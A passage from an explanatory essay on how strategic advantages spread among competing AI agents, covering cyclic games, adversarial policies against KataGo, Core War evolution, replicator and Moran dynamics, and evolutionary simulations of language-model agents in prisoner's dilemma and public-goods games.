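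Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, proved that every game of the kind in their title, with two players in equivalent positions, is the sum of a ranked part and a cyclic part. If $\phi(v,w)$ is agent $v$'s advantage over agent $w$, then

$$\phi(v,w) = \big[f(v)-f(w)\big] + c(v,w).$$

The first part is the difference between two agents' ratings, as in Elo. The second part averages to zero for every agent, so an agent with an advantage over one opponent always has a disadvantage against another.

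Converting each winning percentage into a lead in Elo points lets us separate the parts. An agent's rating is its average lead over everyone in the pool, counting its lead over itself as zero. In the example above, every agent has one lead of 382 points and one deficit of 382, so all the ratings are zero and the game is entirely cyclic. If C instead beat A only 60% of the time, C's lead over A would be 70 points. A's rating would then be $(0+382-70)/3=104$, B's would be 0 and C's would be −104.

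| Match | Actual lead | Ranked part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 382 | 104 | 278 |
| B over C | 382 | 104 | 278 |
| C over A | 70 | −208 | 278 |

By rating, A is the strongest agent and C the weakest, and A should beat C 77% of the time. In fact C wins 60% of their games. (Elo ratings fitted in the usual way would be closer together but in the same order.)

A large cyclic part causes problems for self-play, a common training method in which a program learns by playing against its latest version. Balduzzi and colleagues illustrate this with the disc game. Each agent is a point on a disc, and it beats any agent less than half a turn ahead and loses to any less than half a turn behind. A program that keeps learning to beat its latest version can go round the disc forever, beating each previous version without getting any better against the other agents overall.

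Cycles are also easy to miss. Anyone who had seen only rock and paper would conclude that paper is better. Similarly, a model that loses to every other model in a benchmark might still beat next year's leader.

Balduzzi and colleagues note that cycles often arise when players move at the same time or hide information, as businesses frequently do. There is less direct evidence of cycles among language models. A cycle has to occur within one game, so He and colleagues' finding that different models win different games doesn't establish one. The three flagship models Liang and Xu studied form no cycle, because their overall ranking also holds in every pairing once both roles are counted.

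Knowing the opponent can be valuable even without a full cycle. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* calculates what an owner would gain in Cournot competition by looking up the best model to use against each opponent. On the measure that combines score and cost, this gave 80.7 out of 100, compared with 72.6 for the best single model. The best method that had to learn from results without knowing the opponent reached only 47.7. A firm with several models and good information about its rivals might therefore do better than one with the highest-rated model.

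### Why cycles may shrink as skill grows

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that cycles matter less among the strongest players. They compare a game to a spinning top, where height is skill and the width at each height is the number of styles of about equal strength that beat one another in cycles. The top is narrow at both ends because there are few ways to play extremely well and few ways to lose to everyone. It is widest in the middle, where players have many styles, each with weaknesses that another can exploit.

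"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" first proves that games such as Go contain enormous cycles of strategies. Each strategy uses its opening moves to signal its identity, reads its opponent's signal, and then wins or loses on purpose according to a table built into both. The table can contain any cycle, so the length of the longest one depends on how much the players can signal before the result is settled. This allows a cycle of at least 47 strategies in noughts and crosses and at least $2^{1000}$ in Go. No sensible competitor would play like this, so the proof is little evidence of how often real competitors meet a cycle.

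To study more ordinary play, Czarnecki and colleagues generated about 1,000 agents for most of their games, mainly by varying how hard a program searched for good moves. They found the mixture of agents that no other agent could beat on average, set those agents aside as the top layer, and repeated the process with the rest. A layer with many agents means many competing styles. In all nine real games they studied, including Go on a tiny board and StarCraft, the layers were largest at middling skill and shrank towards the top. In Colonel Blotto, by contrast, the layers kept growing with skill, because a stronger player needs to mix among more ways of dividing the same force.

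If competition between AI agents has the shape of a spinning top, a general advantage should become more decisive as models improve. But Czarnecki and colleagues chose games that people play for pleasure, and they argue that people enjoy these games partly because practice helps them win. Nobody designed markets or wars to reward practice, and rival firms or armies that spread limited resources over several fronts are in much the same position as players of Colonel Blotto, a game where cycles grow with skill. Their theory also covers only two-player zero-sum games, which excludes most business.

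### How a weak program beat KataGo

KataGo is a Go program that plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat it. This attacker practised against a fixed copy of KataGo until it found positions in which KataGo made serious mistakes. It eventually won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Yet it played Go so badly otherwise that it lost to human amateurs, whom KataGo beats.

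The attacking program's most effective method was to let KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group and then gradually surround the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save the ring. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the researchers, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games in 2023 without a computer's help during play.

This seems to conflict with the spinning-top account, since KataGo is far stronger than any human player. But KataGo may still be far from perfect play, where the account predicts the fewest cycles. Czarnecki and colleagues also expected cycles to be more of a problem for trained programs than for people, and cited weaknesses that human players had found in OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2.

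Later defences were only partly successful. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), by Tom Tseng, Euan McLean and colleagues, tested three. The first trained KataGo on hand-made examples of the attack, but a newly trained attacker still won 91% of games. The second retrained defender and attacker against each other over several rounds, in a small arms race, and a new attacker won 81%. The third used a Go program built with a different kind of neural network, and the attacker won 78%. Some of the defences stopped the known attacks, but most of the new attacks were variations on the same ring.

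The attackers could practise as much as they liked against a fixed copy of their target, which competitors often can't do. Releasing a model's weights gives rivals the same opportunity. This kind of attack should be harder against a company that sells access to its model over the internet, because the company can limit how often customers test the model and can change it afterwards.

### Whether competition makes agents stronger in general

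KataGo learned mainly by playing itself, so it had faced few opponents as strange as the attacker. Competition against more varied opponents might produce more general strength. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi et al., 2026), a collaboration between Sakana AI and MIT, examined this in Core War, a 1984 programming game in which small programs share a computer's memory and try to crash each other. The title refers to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay in the same place, much as species in a biological arms race have to keep evolving to keep up with their rivals.

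The researchers first evolved programs against a single unchanging opponent. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, repeatedly modified existing programs, and the search kept the best program of each behavioural type to avoid settling on one approach too early. After 1,000 steps against each of 294 human-written programs, the evolved programs collectively beat or tied 96.3% of the human-written ones. On average, though, a single evolved program beat or tied only 27.9%, because most were specialised to the one opponent they had evolved against.

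The full method starts with one program and evolves a second to beat it. The third has to do well against the first two, the fourth against the first three, and so on. Kumar and colleagues ran this process from 96 different starting programs and tested each round's winner against 317 human-written programs it had not faced while evolving. Later winners beat or tied a larger share of them. One winner that the researchers chose as an example beat or tied 84.5%.

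The winners from different starting points also came to behave more alike, doing well and badly against the same opponents, but their code remained as varied as before. Kumar and colleagues compare this with the separate evolution of eyes in mammals and insects. The convergence was weak and visible only across many runs, and they estimate that complete convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

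There were 77% fewer three-way cycles when new programs had to face ten earlier winners instead of only the latest one. General performance improved even when they faced only the latest winner. Competition between firms may be closer to facing only the latest winner, since a firm has little reason to prepare for products that have left the market.

An important difference between the Core War experiment and a real arms race is that the earlier programs never change, so no opponent responds to the newest winner. *Digital Red Queen*, Sakana AI's own summary of the work, acknowledges that agents evolving at the same time would resemble the real world more closely. In preliminary tests, using a more capable language model made no significant difference, so the experiment gives little support to the idea that better models produce better competitors.

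The number of opponents also mattered in Czarnecki and colleagues' training experiments, where each new agent had to beat the current group on average. In the real games, training cycled when groups were small. Once the group passed a critical size, training reached the best strategies in almost every case, though no group was large enough in the disc game.

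## How an advantage spreads through a population

Biologists developed equations for how genes with higher fitness increase their share of a population, and the same equations apply to any population in which some types grow faster than others.

### A constant advantage

Suppose that a share $x$ of a population consists of strong agents and the rest are weak. A generation is one round of selection, which could be a day of trading or a yearly contract. If each type grows in proportion to its fitness, $f_S$ for the strong and $f_W$ for the weak, the share of strong agents in the next generation is

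$$x' = \frac{x f_S}{x f_S + (1-x) f_W}.$$

The bottom of the fraction is the population's average fitness. The share of weak agents, $1-x'$, has the same bottom, so dividing one share by the other removes it:

$$\frac{x'}{1-x'} = \frac{f_S}{f_W}\cdot\frac{x}{1-x}.$$

In the odds form of the discrete replicator equation, each generation multiplies the strong type's odds by the ratio of its fitness to the weak type's. The odds are the strong type's share divided by the weak type's share, so a share of 20% means odds of 0.25.

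If strong agents are 5% fitter and start at 1% of the population, their odds begin at 1/99. At a share of 99% their odds are 99, which is 9,801 times higher. Getting there takes

$$n = \frac{\ln 9801}{\ln 1.05} \approx 188 \text{ generations.}$$

The strong agents make up 1.6% of the population after 10 generations, 10% after 50, 50% after 94, and 94% after 150. Their advantage is 5% throughout, although the steep climb in the middle can look like a breakthrough.

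| Fitness advantage | Generations from 1% to 99% | If a generation lasts a week |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 924 | 18 years |
| 5% | 188 | 3.6 years |
| 20% | 50 | 1 year |
| 100% | 13 | 3 months |

Hendrycks stresses that how far an advantage spreads depends on the number of generations, not calendar time. He expects that AI systems will eventually go through many generations in minutes, which would let even a 1% advantage spread quickly.

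Because the odds grow by a constant factor, their logarithm rises in a straight line whose slope measures the advantage. A rise in market share from 10% to 20% multiplies the odds by 2.25, while one from 50% to 60% multiplies them by only 1.5, so equal gains in percentage points can reflect different advantages. *Observation delays can bias inference of selective advantage in evolutionary competition* (2026) applies this method to variants of a virus and notes that if the advantage changes over time, the slope describes only the period the data cover.

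A 5% higher payoff need not mean a 5% higher fitness. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, give a common formula that links the two,

$$f = 1 - w + w\pi,$$

where $\pi$ is the payoff and $w$ is the intensity of selection. At $w=0$ payoffs have no effect on growth, and at $w=1$ nothing else does. If weak agents earn 1 and strong agents earn 1.05, then $w=0.1$ gives the strong a fitness advantage of only 0.5%, and the rise from 1% to 99% takes about 1,840 generations. A market in which customers can hardly tell good agents from bad ones has a low $w$.

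*On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics* (Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, 2024) derives the replicator equation from imitation as well as reproduction. In the imitation model, each agent occasionally compares its payoff with that of a random other agent and, if the other did better, copies it with a probability proportional to the difference. Imitation and reproduction lead to the same equation when changes from one round to the next are small, but they can differ when changes are large. Even in a simple game with two options, where each option's payoff falls as more agents choose it, reproduction always settles at an equilibrium, but imitation can overshoot it repeatedly and sometimes becomes chaotic. The equation is therefore less reliable for a market in which many firms switch agents at once.

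### Chance and the single newcomer

The replicator equation assumes a population so large that luck averages out. But a new type of agent may begin as a single copy, which a few unlucky encounters can eliminate, however good it is. The Moran process, which the statistician Patrick Moran introduced in 1958, accounts for this luck. The population always has $N$ agents. At each step, one agent copies itself, with fitter agents more likely to do so, and the copy replaces a random agent.

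Let $r$ be the fitness of a strong agent divided by that of a weak one, and let $\phi_i$ be the probability that $i$ strong agents eventually become the whole population. The number of strong agents rises when a strong agent replaces a weak one and falls when a weak agent replaces a strong one. Whatever $i$ is, a fall is $1/r$ times as likely as a rise. It follows that

$$\phi_{i+1}-\phi_i = \frac{1}{r}\,(\phi_i-\phi_{i-1}),$$

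so each additional strong agent adds $1/r$ times as much to the chance of success as the one before it. With no strong agents the chance is 0, and with $N$ it is 1, so all these additions sum to 1:

$$\phi_1\left(1+\frac1r+\frac1{r^2}+\dots+\frac1{r^{N-1}}\right)=1, \quad\text{which gives}\quad \phi_1=\frac{1-1/r}{1-1/r^N}.$$

This is the fixation probability of a single newcomer. If the newcomer is no better than the rest, every term in the sum is 1 and its chance is $1/N$. The table shows the chance of fixation in a population of 100 for different starting numbers of copies.

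| Copies at the start | 5% fitter | Equally fit | 5% less fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8% | 1% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 39% | 10% | 0.4% |
| 50 | 92% | 50% | 7.1% |

Chance eliminates a single newcomer with a 5% advantage more than 95% of the time. A slightly worse agent that already makes up half the population is more likely to take over than a slightly better one that starts alone. Luck matters little for a large developer, which can give a new model to thousands of customers on its first day. It matters much more for a start-up, or for a clever strategy that one user happens to find.

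A newcomer with an advantage faces most of its risk of dying out early, while it is still rare. *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context* (Joshi, Halder and colleagues, 2026) uses the Wright–Fisher model, in which a new generation replaces the whole population at once. In this model, a single newcomer with a 5% advantage has about a 35% chance of leaving no copies in the next generation. If its advantage $s$ is small and the population is large, its chance of fixation is about $2s$, twice the Moran result, so it still usually fails. The paper also shows that a newcomer can do much better if its presence enlarges the whole population, especially while it is still rare. An AI agent that attracts new customers to a market might benefit in this way.

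An improvement can spread even if most attempts to introduce it fail. If newcomers with the same 5% advantage arrive one at a time, the chance that at least one of the first 15 takes over is better than even. An open market with many small experiments could therefore find improvements that any one experimenter would probably lose.

*Structural symmetry in evolutionary games* (2015) notes that the fixation probability stays the same even when agents can replace only their neighbours in a network, provided every agent has the same number of neighbours. *Stochasticity and evolutionary stability* shows that as the population grows, luck matters less and the Moran process approaches the replicator equation.

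In the Moran process, one type takes over even when all are equally fit, so a takeover doesn't prove that the winner was better. Agents may also change in a particular direction because of how they make new versions of themselves, rather than because some succeed more than others. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* therefore includes a neutral condition without selection as a baseline for measuring the effects of selection.

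### When fitness depends on the other agents

An agent that does well by exploiting weak opponents will meet fewer of them as it spreads. Its fitness is then frequency-dependent, meaning that it depends on how common each type is. Suppose that agents meet at random and that their payoffs are their fitness:

| | Against a strong agent | Against a weak agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong agent gets** | 2 | 4 |
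| **Weak agent gets** | 1 | 3 |

When a share $x$ of the population is strong, a strong agent averages $2x+4(1-x)=4-2x$ and a weak one averages $x+3(1-x)=3-2x$. Strong agents always average 1 more, so they take over. But the population's average payoff is $3-x$, which falls from 3 when all agents are weak to 2 when all are strong. The takeover speeds up as payoffs fall, because a lead of 1 is a larger fraction of a smaller payoff. Strong agents go from 1% to 99% of the population in about 23 generations.

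These payoffs are a prisoner's dilemma in which being strong means defecting. If two strong agents get 0 from each other instead of 2, the game becomes Chicken. A strong agent now averages $4-4x$, and the two types do equally well when

$$4-4x=3-2x, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad x=\tfrac12.$$

Strong agents do better and spread when they make up less than half the population, but do worse and decline when they make up more, so their share settles at one half. Everyone gets 2 on average, as in the first version. In a finite population, chance would eventually eliminate one type, but Traulsen and Hauert note that the expected time until then grows exponentially with population size.

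In both versions, strong agents destroy value as well as take it, since a strong and a weak agent get 5 between them while two weak ones get 6. But the negotiation experiments mostly found that more capable agents together realised more of the available surplus, at least when delay carried little penalty. If two strong agents each got 4 when they met, strong agents would take over and the average payoff would rise from 3 to 4. The same advantage over weak agents can therefore leave the population richer or poorer, depending on how much strong agents get from each other.

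*The impact of random frequency-dependent mutations on the average population fitness* (Huang, Werner and Traulsen, 2012) examines how often a new type makes a population worse off. The model starts with a population of one type, the residents, and introduces a second. It draws three payoffs independently at random: what newcomers get from each other, what they get from residents, and what residents get from them. If each payoff has a 20% chance of exceeding what residents get from one another, the newcomers die out 80% of the time, lower the average payoff 12.8% of the time and raise it 7.2% of the time. They are more likely to lower the average than to raise it whenever that chance is below about 29%. If fitness didn't depend on the other agents, successful newcomers could never lower the average. Developers don't choose their agents' payoffs at random, so the percentages don't carry over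 to AI, but the model shows that a type can succeed without benefiting the population.

Frequency dependence can also protect weaker agents that are already common. Suppose two new agents each get 4 when they meet, because they share an efficient way of making deals, while two old agents each get 3, and a new and an old agent each get 1. The new type then does better only if it makes up more than 40% of the population, and below that it shrinks. *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language* analyses a similar problem, since the ability to speak is of little use to the only speaker. When an advantage grows with the number of individuals who have it, a single newcomer's chance of taking over falls sharply. A developer could get past such a threshold by releasing many copies at once or by making its agents compatible with existing ones.

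Group size can change which model wins. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) tests language models in a game where players contribute to avert a shared loss. Selection within one small group favours the model that contributes least, but at moderate and high risk a different model wins once the group reaches seven or eight agents.

### A larger share is not a better model

In the example of a 5% advantage, the population's average fitness rises from almost 1 to almost 1.05 over 188 generations because weak agents become rarer, even though no agent improves. Traulsen and Hauert call this kind of selection non-innovative, because a type that dies out never returns and no new type appears.

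Average fitness also rises only while the agents differ in fitness. Hendrycks cites a theorem by the statistician Ronald Fisher that the rate of adaptation is proportional to the variation in the population. In the same example, average fitness rises by about 0.0006 per generation when the population is evenly split, by only 0.00002 when 99% of it is strong, and not at all at fixation, when every agent is strong.

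Capability can also grow without changing shares. If every developer's agents become 5% fitter, the ratio between them stays the same and so do the odds. A model can lose share without getting worse because, when there are several types, a type's share grows only if its fitness is above the population's average. A model with a fitness of 1.05 gains share while the average is 1, but starts to lose it when a newcomer with a fitness of 1.10 pushes the average above 1.05. Its developer then has to keep improving the model to keep its customers.

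Better agents have to come from outside the equation, for example from developers who train new models or users who revise an agent's instructions. Selection alone cannot increase the fitness ratio, but the ratio can grow if a larger share brings in money for that work.

### What has to hold for the equations to apply

An advantage spreads only if it is heritable, as Lewontin's conditions require. Suppose strong agents are 5% fitter, but 1% of their copies come out weak. Jiao and Waxman (2024), in *Discrete vs. continuous dynamics in biology*, solve the equation for a population with such errors. In this example, their solution gives a final share of strong agents of 79%, compared with 100% without these errors. If more than about 4.8% of copies come out weak, the strong type disappears.

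There is good evidence that AI models inherit some traits. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and build new ones by training existing ones further. Models descended from the same original resembled each other more than unrelated ones did. Their traits also drifted, for instance from supporting many languages towards English only. The study compared the models' published descriptions and other listed details, such as their licences, so it doesn't establish that a descendant bargains as well as its parent.

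The differences between types also have to persist for one type to become dominant. If the advantage changes from one generation to the next, the odds are multiplied by each generation's ratio in turn. Suppose that a 5% advantage shrinks by a tenth every generation because rivals are catching up. Over all later generations, the odds then grow by a factor of only 1.64, which is too little to make a type dominant unless it already was. A type that starts at 1% of the population never gets past 1.6%, and one that starts at 50% never gets past 62%.

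There must also be enough rounds of selection before a newer model replaces the current one. If users reconsider their choice every week and a model stays current for six months, selection runs for 26 generations. In that time, a model with a 5% fitness advantage would grow from a 1% share to 3.5%, while one with twice the fitness of its rivals would take over in 13 weeks.

Finally, there must be few new entrants. If newcomers replace 1% of the population in every generation and all of them are weak, the strong type again levels off at 79%. If some newcomers are stronger than the strong type, they start to take over instead. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), 512 simulated users imitate more successful peers but sometimes change their agents at random, and no type ever makes up the whole population.

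Copying meets the first requirement best, because a copy of a model's weights is identical to the original. Copying a strategy is less exact, since instructions that work for one model may not work for another. Copiers also have to recognise success. In one standard formula that Traulsen and Hauert describe, an imitator who compares payoffs of 1.05 and 1 ends up with the better type 51.2% of the time. A single better newcomer in a population of 100 then takes over 4.9% of the time, almost exactly as often as in the Moran process. So selection can work even when imitators are poor judges, but it takes many rounds. Copying also removes differences between owners, as it did when Microsoft built Edge on Chrome's technology.

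Purchases spread a successful agent as long as new customers get the same agent as earlier ones. Developers often update their models, so a customer who follows a friend's recommendation may get something different. Customers also weigh price, habit and reputation, so the agents that spread most may not be the most strategically capable. Project Deal suggested that customers may also not notice when one agent serves them better. In that case selection is weak, new models may arrive long before the better agent has spread, and chance or marketing can decide which agent spreads.

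Reinvestment can spread an advantage even if nobody notices it, because an agent that earns more has more to trade with in the next round. But the spread can be slow. If a strong trader earns 10% per round and a weak one earns 5%, the strong trader's return is twice as high, but the ratio of their wealth grows by only 4.8% per round ($1.10/1.05$). The strong trader needs about 198 rounds to go from 1% to 99% of their combined wealth, or about 381 if both owners withdraw half their profits. It must also keep earning 10% as its wealth grows, even though large trades tend to move prices against the trader. Investors who bring money from elsewhere can undo many rounds of growth at once.

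## Evolutionary simulations with language models

The replicator equation and the Moran process take payoffs as given. Researchers have begun to measure those payoffs by having language models play games, and then to let the higher-scoring agents multiply. Such a simulation shows which model spreads if the competing types are different models. Simulations whose types are different instructions to one model show which instructions spread, so they provide little evidence about whether a more capable model displaces a weaker one.

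*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2025), an early study, used the donor game, in which one agent gives something up so that another gains more. The recipient doesn't repay the giver, but agents who hear about the gift may be generous to the giver later. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) summarises the result as a ranking, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet first, Gemini 1.5 Flash second and GPT-4o third. However, *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that each model played only against itself. The ranking therefore compares three separate societies. A model can form the richest society and still become less common in a population it shares with a more selfish model.

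### Language models among simple programs

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models: Evidence from Evolutionary Game Theory*, put different language models into one population with some very simple programs. The agents played the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs from the earlier example (5, 3, 1 and 0). Most tournaments had 24 agents, with two copies each of ten programs and two language models.

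The programs included tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move. Grim trigger cooperates until its opponent defects, then always defects from then on. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move after scoring 5 or 3 and switches after scoring 1 or 0. A Bayesian program estimated how likely its opponent was to be using each of four simple strategies and chose the best reply to the most likely one.

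In each of five phases, every agent played every other agent. The models were given the payoffs, the previous moves and the chance that the match would end after each round, and had to explain each move before making it. Over seven tournaments they made almost 32,000 decisions.

After each phase, Payne and Alloui-Cros calculated each type's average score per move, $F$, and the average of those scores across all types, $\bar F$. A type with $N$ copies then received

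$$N' = N\left(\frac{F}{\bar F}\right)^2$$

copies for the next phase, rounded to a whole number. If the total came out too high, the lowest-scoring type lost the extra copies, and if it came out too low, the highest-scoring type gained the missing ones.

Squaring makes selection stronger, but rounding can cancel small advantages. A type with two copies and a score 5% above average would get $2 \times 1.05^2 = 2.2$ copies, which rounds to two. This would repeat every phase, so the type would never grow, although the replicator equation predicts that a type with a lasting 5% advantage eventually takes over. Unless the total needed adjusting, a type with two copies had to score about 12% above average to gain one and about 13% below average to lose one. Five phases also allow only four rounds of selection.

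The main experiment used two older models (GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash) and two newer ones (GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash). Each pair played in tournaments where a match had a 10% or 25% chance of ending after each round. The newer pair also played in a tournament with a 75% chance, and in one with a 10% chance where a randomly playing agent returned after each phase. The last tournament started with four copies each of three language models, the Bayesian program and the random player. The table shows how many copies were left in the fifth phase. It uses the researchers' population counts, which differ slightly from their discussion of two of the tournaments.

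| Models | Chance of ending | Gemini | OpenAI | Largest type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 10% | 2 | 2 | Win-stay, lose-shift (6) |
| Older | 25% | 2 | 2 | Tit for tat (3) |
| Newer | 10% | 2 | 3 | Bayesian (7) |
| Newer | 25% | 2 | 2 | None (all had 2) |
| Newer | 75% | 16 | 0 | Gemini (16) |
| Newer, random player returns | 10% | 3 | 2 | Bayesian and a forgiving tit for tat (4 each) |
| Three models | 10% | 6 | 3 | Gemini and Bayesian (6 each) |

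Payne and Alloui-Cros found that the newer models scored more per move than the older ones. In the main experiment, though, only OpenAI's newer agents increased in number, from two to three. The older and newer models never shared a population, so no newer model could displace an older one.

A better model also didn't score higher against every opponent. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 37.7 points per match against win-stay, lose-shift, compared with 29.3 for Gemini 1.5 Flash, mainly because it cooperated more steadily. Against grim trigger, which defects for the rest of the match once its opponent defects, it averaged 21.9, compared with 24.6 for the older model. Matches varied in length, so luck may account for some of these differences.

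The Bayesian program did better than either newer model when the chance of ending was 10%, although it is far simpler. Two of the four strategies it considered, tit for tat and grim trigger, were in the population, which presumably helped. It did much worse among the older models, finishing with three copies, and it died out when the chance of ending was 75%.

When a match has a 75% chance of ending after each round, defecting is the better choice, because with these payoffs cooperation is worthwhile only if the chance of another round is at least 50%. In the tournament with that 75% chance, Gemini cooperated in only 2.2% of its moves and grew from 2 copies to 4, 8 and 17, before falling to 16. The only other survivor was a version of tit for tat that opens by defecting. OpenAI's model cooperated in 95.7% of its moves and had disappeared by the third phase.

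Yet the two models' average scores were close, at 2.207 for Gemini and 2.171 for OpenAI's model. Payne and Alloui-Cros explain that a type grows by beating the population's average in each phase, which Gemini did and OpenAI's model did not. The averages also cover different phases, because OpenAI's model played only while there were still many cooperators to earn points with. Gemini's average includes the last two phases, when nearly everyone left was defecting and earning about 1 point per move. Its takeover therefore lowered the population's average score, as the spread of defectors does in the simplest version of the game.

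Gemini was more strategically capable than OpenAI's model in this setting. It cooperated 85% of the time when the chance of the match ending after each round was 10%, 77% when it was 25%, and almost never when it was 75%. OpenAI's model cooperated more as the chance of ending rose, even though this made cooperation a worse strategy. In one case where Gemini cooperated in the 75% tournament, its explanation gave the expected length of the match as 4 rounds instead of 1.33, which suggests that its reasoning affected its moves. But a program that always defects, which needs no reasoning, would have played that tournament almost exactly as Gemini did, and the ten programs did not include one.

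In the tournament with three language models, all three cooperated more than 92% of the time. Claude 3 Haiku was the most forgiving. It cooperated 63% of the time immediately after an opponent had exploited it, compared with 9% for Gemini, and still finished with five copies. OpenAI's model fell from five copies to three in one phase. The adjustment rule may have exaggerated its weakness, because the lowest-scoring type loses all the extra copies even if it is only slightly behind.

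Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition of the main experiment only once, so a gain of one agent could easily be luck. Luck is unlikely to explain the 75% result, which is large and consistent across phases. All five language models are now several generations old.

### Aggressive and cooperative strategies from one model

In a benchmark that Richard Willis and co-authors published in 2025, the researchers ask a model to describe a complete strategy in words and turn the description into a computer program. The programs then play without calling the model again, which makes it easy to repeat a simulation hundreds of times. Zúñiga Bolívar applied the method to four newer models: GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

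Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for each of three kinds of prompt. The first kind asked for a strategy directly, the second disguised the game as a real situation such as a trade negotiation, and the third had the model criticise and rewrite its first attempt. The strategies played matches of 1,000 rounds. Their average payoffs determined the fitness of aggressive, cooperative and neutral agents in a Moran process with 12 agents, which ran until all 12 had the same attitude. Zúñiga Bolívar repeated this 500 times for each setting.

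The table shows the number of model and prompt combinations, out of 12, in which each attitude won more runs than the other two. In the noisy versions, each move had a 10% chance of being flipped to its opposite.

| Starting population | Cooperative led | Neutral led | Aggressive led | Runs that aggressive strategies won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of each | 10 | 2 | 0 | 2–27% |
| 4 of each, with noise | 7 | 2 | 3 | 14–40% |
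| 8 aggressive, 2 of each other | 3 (and 1 tie with neutral) | 1 | 7 | 12–65% |
| 8 aggressive, 2 of each other, with noise | 0 | 0 | 12 | 52–77% |

Four of the ten leads in the first row are only one or two percentage points, within the margin of error. All four are over neutral strategies, which behave much like cooperative ones. The more reliable finding is that aggressive strategies won less often than the 33% expected by chance, for every model and every prompt. Even when they started with eight of the 12 agents, they won less often than the 67% expected by chance if there was no noise. With noise, they exceeded 67% in three of the 12 combinations.

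Aggression fails in these matches because the other side retaliates for a long time. Among the strategies GPT-5.4 Mini produced from the direct prompt, two cooperative strategies each earned 3.00 per round when they played each other. An aggressive strategy earned only 1.08 against a cooperative one, which soon stopped cooperating. Noise weakens this defence, since an accidental defection can make two cooperative strategies retaliate against each other.

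Zúñiga Bolívar warns that prompts that improve strategies may also help aggression take over. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 criticised and rewrote its strategies, the aggressive ones won 23% of the balanced runs without noise, up from 2%, and 59% of the runs that started with an aggressive majority, up from 12%. But the rewritten aggressive strategies behaved much more like the cooperative ones. The gap between how often the two kinds cooperated shrank from 56 percentage points to 16. Two aggressive strategies also earned 2.43 per round against each other, up from 1.00, so a population they took over would lose much less than one taken over by the original aggressive strategies.

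These results don't show whether a capable model displaces a weaker one, because a single model wrote all the strategies in each population. Selection could only favor some of that model's attitudes over others. With the direct prompt, aggressive strategies won 14% of balanced runs for GPT-4o and 2% for GPT-5.4 Mini, but this comparison doesn't settle the question either, because the two models' strategies never competed against each other. Zúñiga Bolívar leaves populations that mix models from different companies to future work.

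### Groups of dozens

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis and three co-authors simulate competition between models as well as between attitudes. Each of the 512 simulated users had an agent from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini, instructed to act either selfishly or for the collective, which makes six types of agent. As in the earlier benchmark, the models had written their strategies as programs beforehand.

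In each generation, users took part in four games in random groups of either 4 or 64. Each user then compared results with one other user and copied that user's model and attitude with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}},$$

where $\Delta$ is how much more the other user earned, on a scale from 0 to 1. An advantage of 0.1 raises the probability only from 50% to 52.5%, but the users had 2,000 generations in which to copy each other.

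The simulations used three games. In the public goods game, each contribution doubles in value and the whole group shares it equally. In the collective risk game, everyone receives a benefit if at least half the group contributes. In the common pool game, players harvest a stock that regrows unless they take too much. The table gives each model's average share over the last 100 generations of 100 runs, combining its selfish and collective users. Welfare is 0% at the lowest total the group could earn and 100% at the highest.

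| Game | Group size | Claude | Gemini | GPT | Selfish users | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 37% | 44% | 18% | 60% | 65% |
| Public goods | 64 | 9% | 18% | 73% | 89% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 4 | 37% | 17% | 47% | 82% | 57% |
| Collective risk | 64 | 6% | 7% | 87% | 91% | 23% |
| Common pool | 4 | 8% | 84% | 8% | 44% | 91% |
| Common pool | 64 | 47% | 19% | 35% | 81% | 15% |

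Copying successful users led large groups to selfish behaviour and low welfare in all three games, partly because a player's contribution has less effect on their own payoff in a large group. In the public goods game, someone who contributes 1 gets back $2/n$ in a group of $n$, a net loss of 0.50 in a group of 4 and 0.97 in a group of 64. The researchers add that a group of 4 sometimes consists entirely of collective agents by chance, and other users then copy its members because they earn a lot.

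Selfish GPT agents took over most of the population in the public goods game with large groups, even though groups made up mostly of such agents earned close to the least possible. This can happen because a player who contributes nothing always earns more than the contributors in the same group, however badly the group does.

These results differ greatly from Zúñiga Bolívar's, where cooperation usually did well, most likely because two players can retaliate against each other directly. In the larger games, an agent saw only how many others had cooperated in the last round, not who they were, so it couldn't punish one free-rider without hurting the whole group.

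No model's share of users grew in every game. Gemini took 84% of the users in the common pool game with groups of 4, but only 19% with groups of 64. All three models are small and inexpensive, and the study doesn't rank their general capability, so it can't show that the most capable one spread. It also assumes that users know how well other people's agents have done, and that they can switch freely and have no brand loyalty. Participants in Project Deal rated the results of a strong and a weak agent almost equally, which gives some reason to doubt the first assumption.

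### Selection among stronger and weaker models

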